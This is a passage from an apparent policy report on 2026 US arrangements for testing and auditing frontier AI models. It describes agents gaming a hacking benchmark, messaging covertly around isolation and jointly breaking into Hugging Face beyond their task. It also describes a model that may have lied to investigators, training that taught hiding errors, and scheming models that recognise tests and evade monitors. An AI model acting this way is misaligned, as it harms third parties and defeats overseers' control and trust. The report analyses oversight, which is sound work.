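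By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. This suggests that testing had become routine, but the total is a poor measure of how thorough the testing was, because it includes tests both before and after release and may count a short automated run the same as weeks of work by experts. NIST did not list the models or say how many of the evaluations CAISI had published, and outsiders have seen only the few that CAISI chose to release.

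### A secret benchmark and a 30-day window

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In section 3 of the order he gave officials 60 days to set up a new review of frontier models, which works as follows:

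1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning secret tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that description. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects sensitive government systems, decides after consulting other officials.
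3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Confidentiality and security rules are meant to protect the company's secrets.
4. The government and the developer choose these partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure.

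The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offered two days would still comply with the order. The period ends when the model is released to partners, which could be long before the public launch. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are narrow, or if the time is too short.

The criteria are narrow in that the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. Trump's order therefore covers a danger that the Seoul ministers left out and omits the ones they listed, such as help with biological weapons. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model, though CAISI can still test it under its own agreements.

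Trump ended Section 3 by ruling out its use as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so officials cannot use it to make a company wait for approval before a launch. They keep any powers they have under other laws, however. Within days, the administration directed Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its newest models. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance with the order. After seeing a competitor receive such a directive, a company may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request.

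Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The order itself doesn't go that far, but his concern is reasonable. If companies submit models because they fear what officials might otherwise do, more models will get an outside test, but the companies will have no published rule to rely on and no formal decision to appeal.

### The unpublished framework

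Officials completed their "framework", the procedure for submitting models, by the 1 August deadline, one of them confirmed to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House briefed leading companies on 4 August. Trump had told officials to design the framework "with AI developers", but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before that day, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

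The administration has not published the framework, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people. The fullest account is Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Several officials from across the administration, rather than one agency, would run each review.

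Officials reportedly asked for versions as close to launch as possible. Testing these versions is useful because results for an early checkpoint may not hold for the finished product, as AISI found with Claude Mythos Preview. But by then a company may have used the model internally for some time, and it has little time left to fix whatever the reviewers find. Internal use can be dangerous too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents, some running on an unreleased model, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. During a review, the developer's employees would reportedly have limited access to the model, which would reduce this risk for up to a month.

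The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These arguably need testing before release more than closed models do, because a developer cannot withdraw them once people have copies. The exclusion also leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most, though their developers would be unlikely to volunteer. Some companies that release open-weight models in the United States dislike the exclusion because they fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

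By 10 September the White House had not published the framework or said when it might, CBS News reported. Neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disclosed that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive", but he did not say what the reviewers found. The public learned about Astra's attacks in simulation from British testers.

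In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy group, 28 organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns against regulation. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some details for security reasons, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and process. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller developers at a disadvantage and leaves Congress to write laws without knowing what the government already does.

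Keeping the test questions secret makes sense. AISI also hides its questions from developers, and a foreign government that saw the American ones could learn which attacks evaluators know how to detect. This does not justify hiding which kinds of model qualify, who conducts the review or what the reviewers do with their findings. AISI still publishes a general account of its methods.

### The NSA director's two roles

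Publishing the framework would not by itself show whether officials had applied it well. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. No outside expert can catch a mistake, such as a threshold set so high that dangerous models never qualify for the 30-day review.

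The order is slightly ambiguous on this point. Trump assigned "such a determination" to the director right after a passage about setting the threshold, so the phrase might refer only to setting it. But he named no one else to judge individual models, so Liu's reading is probably right in practice. The director must consult other officials, but they all work for the same administration. The NSA also has its own uses for a model that finds software flaws, because the agency breaks into foreign systems as well as defending American ones.

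Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centers to assess models. These are research organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, that outside institutions run for the government on long-term contracts. The Defense Department would appoint some of them as assessors, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. She compares this to FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services after an outside assessment. There are no public criteria for choosing "trusted partners", and Liu also proposes that NIST publish some.

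The centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the developers they assess. This gives them an advantage over an auditor paid by a developer. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to find a technical error in the benchmark, but perhaps less willing to tell their sponsor that it had misused the process. Liu concedes that another assessor would add time and cost, which matters when a review lasts at most 30 days.

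### CAISI loses its public role

Trump put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of carrying out section 3. NIST has only a consultative role, through the commerce secretary, and the order does not mention CAISI. Some officials resented this because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times.

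According to the same report, which cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the executive order. The report says White House officials also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of the new agreements. A White House spokeswoman did not address the claims directly, but said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together.

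OpenAI took CAISI's side and called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI may have preferred CAISI because CAISI's staff know the developers well and have no power to block a launch, while a company might expect security officials to be more willing to delay one. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, worried that overzealous testing by any agency could slow deployment.

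In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November, found that the centre had no permanent leader. The White House forced out one director in April, days after his appointment. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then. The centre has agreements with five of the world's largest developers, but only $10 million a year to carry them out.

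CAISSI had also not resumed publishing. The June halt was supposed to last while the government implemented the executive order, but officials had completed the framework by August, when Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. CAISSI may still be testing as much as before. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that CAISSI's internal work was continuing, and it has a role in the new reviews. But outsiders can no longer judge the quality of that work or tell whether the government found a danger that a company then ignored.

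Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. A month earlier, The Information had reported a more formal plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The two accounts agree that the White House wanted CAISSI staff to report to it, but both rely on anonymous sources.

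Critics fear that the White House could alter or soften findings to suit the technology industry. The Associated Press gives no example of this happening, but a change to a report would be hard to detect while CAISSI publishes nothing. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and perhaps more money, both of which would help a unit with a small budget and no permanent director.

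The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISSI, and its reply did not address the halted publications or the reporting arrangement. It said that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy, and had commissioned his council of science advisers to write a report on risks. It added that he would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people".

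### The four layers of the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name reflects an order he issued the same day, which told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Accord is about present frontier models, not only hypothetical systems that surpass humans. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, in which each company agrees to four "layers of controls and audits":

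1. Internal controls. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team. Its members check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
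3. An external auditor or evaluator. This outsider, who must be independent, assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work.
4. A board committee. An independent committee of the company's directors oversees the system, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

The third layer is a firmer promise than the companies' "how, if at all" wording at Seoul. The fourth also matters, because an auditor who reports only to the team that built the controls is easy to ignore, while directors who have received a written warning may later have to explain why they did nothing. The second layer probably changes less, since the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out that many developers already had internal safety teams.

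The Accord's six signatories wrote of the duties of "every company" that trains and deploys frontier models, but the Accord covers only those six. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among them, and neither are the many businesses that deploy other companies' models.

### What the external auditor has to check

Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. The Accord does not require the auditor to assess whether the controls are good enough. Suppose a developer sets its monitoring to flag an agent that sends more than a thousand requests to an outside website. If the auditor confirmed that the alarm works at that threshold, the developer would have met the Accord, even if an agent needs only ten requests to break in.

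The Accord also does not require the auditor to test a model. The auditor could instead examine records, interview staff and watch a demonstration of the monitoring system. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, this is closer to confirmation of the developer's own work than to an independent test of robustness. A good auditor would probably want to do both, and the phrase "auditor or evaluator" allows either.

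The accord also does not specify who appoints the auditor, which in practice leaves the choice, and presumably the bill, to the company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so a common method may come later, but the companies under audit would write it. Those meetings also carry a legal risk. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

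The Accord gives the auditor no right to any particular access. A company could show its auditor only a few selected documents and still call the result an independent assessment. The findings go to the board committee, and the company has no duty to send them to the government or publish even a summary. If the auditor finds a serious failure, the committee should see that the company fixes it, but the Accord sets no deadline or penalty and does not require the company to delay a release. It also does not define "independent", so it is unclear whether it excludes an auditor that earns most of its income from the company or one in which the company has invested.

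### The December timetable

The Accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the signatories. CNA (2026) published a Reuters summary of the White House statement after the meeting.

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. Announce a process for putting in place controls that, among other things, stop models from accessing technical systems in unexpected ways |
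| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place. "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

These dates make the Accord easier to check than it was in September, when a company could have put off hiring an auditor indefinitely. Outsiders will be able to see whether each company has announced a process, and can ask it to name its auditor. But the companies have no deadline for an auditor to finish an assessment. An auditor hired in December may also have little to measure against at first, because the minimum standards may not be ready until a month later. A committee that meets by the end of January may be able to confirm that the company has set up the required parts, but is unlikely to know how well they work.

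The wording also varies. The companies "agreed" to hire an auditor and "committed" to having standards in place, but said only that they "will aim" to hold the board review.

### Whether the Federal Trade Commission could enforce a broken pledge

Trump told a reporter that the Accord was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. But a company can face legal consequences if it misleads its customers about keeping a voluntary promise.

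The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC has used this power in dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow the Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield rules on transferring personal data from Europe, although both schemes were voluntary.

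The FTC would have its best case if a signatory claimed to have done something it had not. For example, a developer that had not hired an independent auditor might announce that one had started work. The FTC could argue that such a statement matters to customers, since the signatories wrote that they wanted to build trust with "customers and the public".

The FTC would find it much harder to act against a developer that hired a friendly auditor, showed it very little and announced that it had met the Accord. The developer could reply, often correctly, that nobody had defined "independent" or "robust". A company that openly withdrew from the Accord would probably not be deceiving anyone. The FTC can punish a false claim about an audit, but it cannot use the Accord to force a company to have one.

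The FTC usually settles a first deception case with an order governing the company's future conduct, and it can seek fines if the company breaks that order. Its privacy orders have often required regular outside assessments for up to 20 years, so a developer that lied about a voluntary audit might be ordered to undergo outside audits.

It is uncertain whether the FTC would bring such a case. In September it confirmed a broad investigation into possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and it can demand documents that would show whether an audit took place. According to Baker Botts, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has said that existing laws will be strictly enforced against bad conduct. But the administration's AI Action Plan told the agency to avoid legal theories that place an undue burden on AI innovation. In *The Federal Trade Commission's Current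 Approach to AI Regulation*, DiResta cites the agency's decision to set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, but says it continues to pursue deceptive claims about AI products. A false claim about an audit looks more like one of those claims than like the Rytr case.

Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. To enforce the Accord this way, he would have to act against companies his colleagues are trying to work with, over an agreement the president signed. State attorneys general, who enforce their states' consumer protection laws, would have less reason to avoid acting.

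### The arguments over self-policing

Trump described the Accord as "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), and he has praised "tremendous self-policing". Robles' *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance defended the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The administration believes that burdensome rules would slow American companies and help China. Ferguson adds that large companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow, which would give the large companies a protective "moat".

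Another argument for starting with a voluntary scheme is that nobody has yet settled how to audit a frontier developer, so a law passed now could lock in poor methods for years. Under the Accord, six companies can try different auditors and methods, and Congress can later require whatever works best. The signatories allowed for this when they wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The argument would be stronger if the companies had to publish something about their audits, because otherwise neither Congress nor rival auditors can learn much from the experiment.

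Critics doubt that companies with a stake in the result will police themselves strictly. Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies in 2023, and three years later OpenAI's agents still broke into Hugging Face. The commitments did not prevent this serious failure, but they may still have helped, since nobody knows what would have happened without them. The Associated Press contrasts AI with the car industry, where government researchers run crash tests, publish the data and set national safety standards.

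Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that decisions of such public consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". In the same report, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role government testing has if the largest companies are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators. In principle, the two could complement each other, because CAISSI tests models for national security risks while private auditors examine how companies run their controls. But neither has to publish its findings. The administration has not said how it will monitor whether companies carry out the Accord, and the companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop working with them.

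## Independent evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outside evaluators work inside their offices, and both connect this with their promises under the White House Accord. Their agreements are early evidence of what such a promise produces when companies write the terms. The practice predates the Accord. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 12 September, 17 days before the Accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside a developer for a period with access to its internal systems and staff. He committed Anthropic to hosting them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

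### Six days at OpenAI

In early July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden flag. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found they could create folders in an internal store of software packages and use the folder names as messages. They used these messages to share tricks, divide up work and, on 11 July, organise the attack on Hugging Face.

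Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR sent two staff members, and a Redwood researcher joined them on contract.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most seem to have wanted information about how OpenAI would score their work. They had discovered within hours how to calculate the flags, and could have passed by submitting them. But they wrongly believed that a scoring program would read their transcripts (records of each agent's actions and reasoning) and disqualify any agent that had not used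 the intended flaw. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but carried on. The researchers found no agent that tried to alert a human.

The researchers first had two days, from the evening of 29 July, and about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back for two days on 5 August and two more on 15 August. On the last visit it gave them a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. To check how complete this was, they drew 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

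They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also could not question the main model behind the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could no longer use it either.

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, many of them several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, the set would contain about a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years to read full time. The researchers therefore used agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read and classify the transcripts and pick out passages for people to check. The agents made mistakes that the researchers missed for some time. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that the agents'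 output was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5 per cent of the agents. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it often took the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

This affects some findings more than others. The existence of the board and the rough number of messages are fairly secure, because the researchers had the messages and could trace a sample back to the agents that wrote them. The account of motives is weaker, because it relies heavily on labels that AI agents assigned and the researchers did not have time to check carefully. The AI agents sorted 100 transcripts from the peak hour of the attack and marked 97 as showing an interest in the scorer.

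METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its standard policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The researchers could not have handled so many records without this help. OpenAI also limited how fast their analysis could run, and raised that limit tenfold between the first visit and the last.

The researchers and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what they did, why they did it and whether they hid it. OpenAI set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' continued break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs, how training had led to this behaviour, and whether similar incidents had happened before. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney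 general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is so far only an allegation, but the agreement had kept the researchers from investigating whether there were earlier incidents.

The day before it agreed to these terms, METR had published its view of what a full investigation should involve. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. METR also saw a use for quicker, narrower inquiries that establish basic facts. The six-day inquiry at OpenAI was of this narrower kind, and it was a good one.

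OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except for the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed the researchers to quote only thirty extracts from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

The researchers also disclosed that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stood by their conclusions. This supports the worry, which also arises with Britain's AISI, that evaluators who need a company's permission may go easy on it. On the forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the kind of access given to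 the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates plane crashes and does not need an airline's consent.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published the same day, says the company had engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The METR and Redwood researchers did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

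### Why evaluators want to see how a model was trained

Outside evaluators usually get a model shortly before its release, when training is almost finished. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deceptive behaviour by AI models, argues that outsiders should also assess the training run, because a test of the final checkpoint comes too late to settle some questions. The hardest of these is whether a model is scheming, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend and hides them.

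The argument depends on models' ability to tell a test from real use. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that this ability could let a deceptive model appear harmless to evaluators. A good result on the final checkpoint could therefore mean either that the model is harmless or that it behaved well because it recognized the test, and evaluators may not be able to tell which by running more tests of the same kind.

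Evaluators can also use training records to check which behaviour earned rewards, compare checkpoints from different dates and read the model's reasoning during training. UA.News reports in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from the user. An evaluator who saw only the finished model might notice that it hid errors, but would struggle to find out how that behaviour arose.

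Earlier evaluation can also cover models that are never released. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so pre-release testing would not have covered it. METR had argued in January 2025 that testing before deployment is not enough because models can be dangerous before the public gets them.

Apollo thinks outsiders can help developers too. A company that wants people to believe its claims about training might have to publish details that rivals could copy. An independent evaluator can examine those details in private and publish only a conclusion. Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than any outsider could, but it says that detecting scheming takes different skills, which a specialist can build by working with several developers. Apollo would get more work if companies accepted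 this argument, and readers who see only its conclusions would have to trust it. Apollo's commercial interest does not weaken the argument about tests and real use, however.

Developers fear for their trade secrets because evaluators work with several companies. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes over redactions. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

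Evaluators also have secrets, such as their test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, treat confidentiality as a problem of protecting both sides. Developers' concerns about secrecy are a strong reason to guard a model's weights and design, but a weaker reason to stop evaluators from talking privately with staff, since a confidentiality agreement can cover a conversation as easily as a document.

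### METR's employee-like access at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

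The evaluators cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture (their internal design). Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when they really matter. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six work apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the six evaluators' findings.

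Anthropic set out four conditions for evaluating a frontier developer properly. Evaluators need the expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong, for example because a model is only pretending to be aligned. They must own no shares in the company and not depend on it for money or operations. They also need access that extends to training and safeguards, and the freedom to publish.

METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the missing information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers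 could publish, though a person familiar with the matter said that Anthropic had since become more open.

METR is the only evaluator with these rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- At the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
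- At the middle tier, evaluators get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
- At the highest, evaluators have employee-like access and similar publication rights.

If SecureBio published nothing, outsiders could not tell whether it was still working or Anthropic had refused permission to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. SecureBio published a pilot review of the previous report.

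Anthropic is also arranging to work with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, on model evaluations, red-teaming and checks on whether models behave as intended. The partnership is at an early stage. Its value as an outside check will depend partly on what other business Accenture does with Anthropic.

Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face. Nvidia, one of the Accord's six signatories, confirmed in September that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, The Next Web reported. If both deals go ahead, one signatory will own a company that evaluates another. Nvidia also sells the chips AI developers rely on. Using Hugging Face as an evaluator would then be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own condition that evaluators be independent, though the Accord would not clearly forbid it.

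Anthropic compared its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but admitted the comparison was imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks it counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of tested procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Six people will indeed leave much unread, but they can still be a useful check if they choose what to read, because Anthropic's staff will not know in advance which records they will open. A bigger difference is that bank examiners have legal powers and a bank cannot send them away, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

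A separate METR review, published on 5 November, gives some idea of how Anthropic handles an awkward finding. METR found that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding came after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down and while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. Anthropic allowed METR to publish it but withheld much of the evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as writing "We redacted a lot" and reports that he accepted this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that disclosing what was driving the speed-up would help others go faster too. The review began before the embedded arrangement and is not part of it, so the new redaction rules have not yet been tested in a comparable case.

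### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It said they would get some of the internal resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, "based on what each evaluation needs". According to ITPro, OpenAI also said the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord.

| Assessor | Task |
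|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and assess the system that monitors its agents |
| Transluce | Find gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models after their main training |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models to help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour |

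In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and earns rewards for success. This training can also reward cheating that the developer misses, so the chosen run suits the question. METR can, within the agreed limits, set its own priorities and examine checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks and the monitoring records.

METR had asked for more in October, when it proposed what it calls an alignment assessment, an attempt to establish the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do. Ideally, independent researchers would have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. As Mother Jones points out, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its first phase is "less expansive" than this proposal.

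METR's study of the monitoring system comes closest to the Accord's requirement for an outside check that a company's controls and monitoring work. A good precedent is METR's October report that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses.

Goodfire's role is less like an audit, because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, likens this to contract work for OpenAI and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models much safer without giving the public an independent judgement of them.

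### What Apollo can examine and publish

Apollo has described its terms in more detail than the other assessors' terms that are publicly known. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. Even if they started on the day of the announcement, they would continue until mid-March 2027, after both deadlines in the Accord's timetable. They will test four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert oversight or safeguards.
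2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not draw out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

For the first claim, Apollo can examine relevant code, training data and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and any model reasoning OpenAI has kept. It might look for cases where a model hid a mistake and still earned a high reward. For the second, it can test checkpoints itself, though a model may pass only because it recognises the tests.

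The third claim depends on the fourth. OpenAI can show Apollo the behaviour that its monitors flagged during internal use, but a lack of flags is reassuring only if the monitors would have caught a real attempt at subversion. If Apollo found that a model could plan subversion without leaving readable traces, a lack of flags would be much weaker evidence that no attempt had occurred.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. Each will set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions Apollo could not assess.

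OpenAI can limit this work. Apollo may study only the claims, models and periods that OpenAI has agreed to. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the reports, including evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information or request redactions simply because the material is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. These terms protect Apollo's freedom to reach critical conclusions, but readers may sometimes have to trust those conclusions without seeing the evidence.

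The rules on conversations are tighter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest people. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee therefore could not warn the assessors about a manager in confidence.

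Apollo also cannot publish information based on a discussion with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an approved engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week during training, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and, if it found one, report it, subject to the redaction rules. If the records were missing or outside its access, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose that and explain how the refusal limited the conclusions.

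The attestation rule gives a company the chance to correct errors before publication, which is fair because staff can be mistaken or repeat rumours. But OpenAI could also correct errors by commenting on a draft. Under the rule, a company can keep a true statement out of the report by doing nothing, although readers may learn that it declined to confirm something.

METR's standard policy is not to accept payment for independent assessments. It is unclear whether OpenAI pays the other three evaluators, though it will give Apollo the tools and computing power for its tests.

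### Altman's pledge and the dismissals at OpenAI

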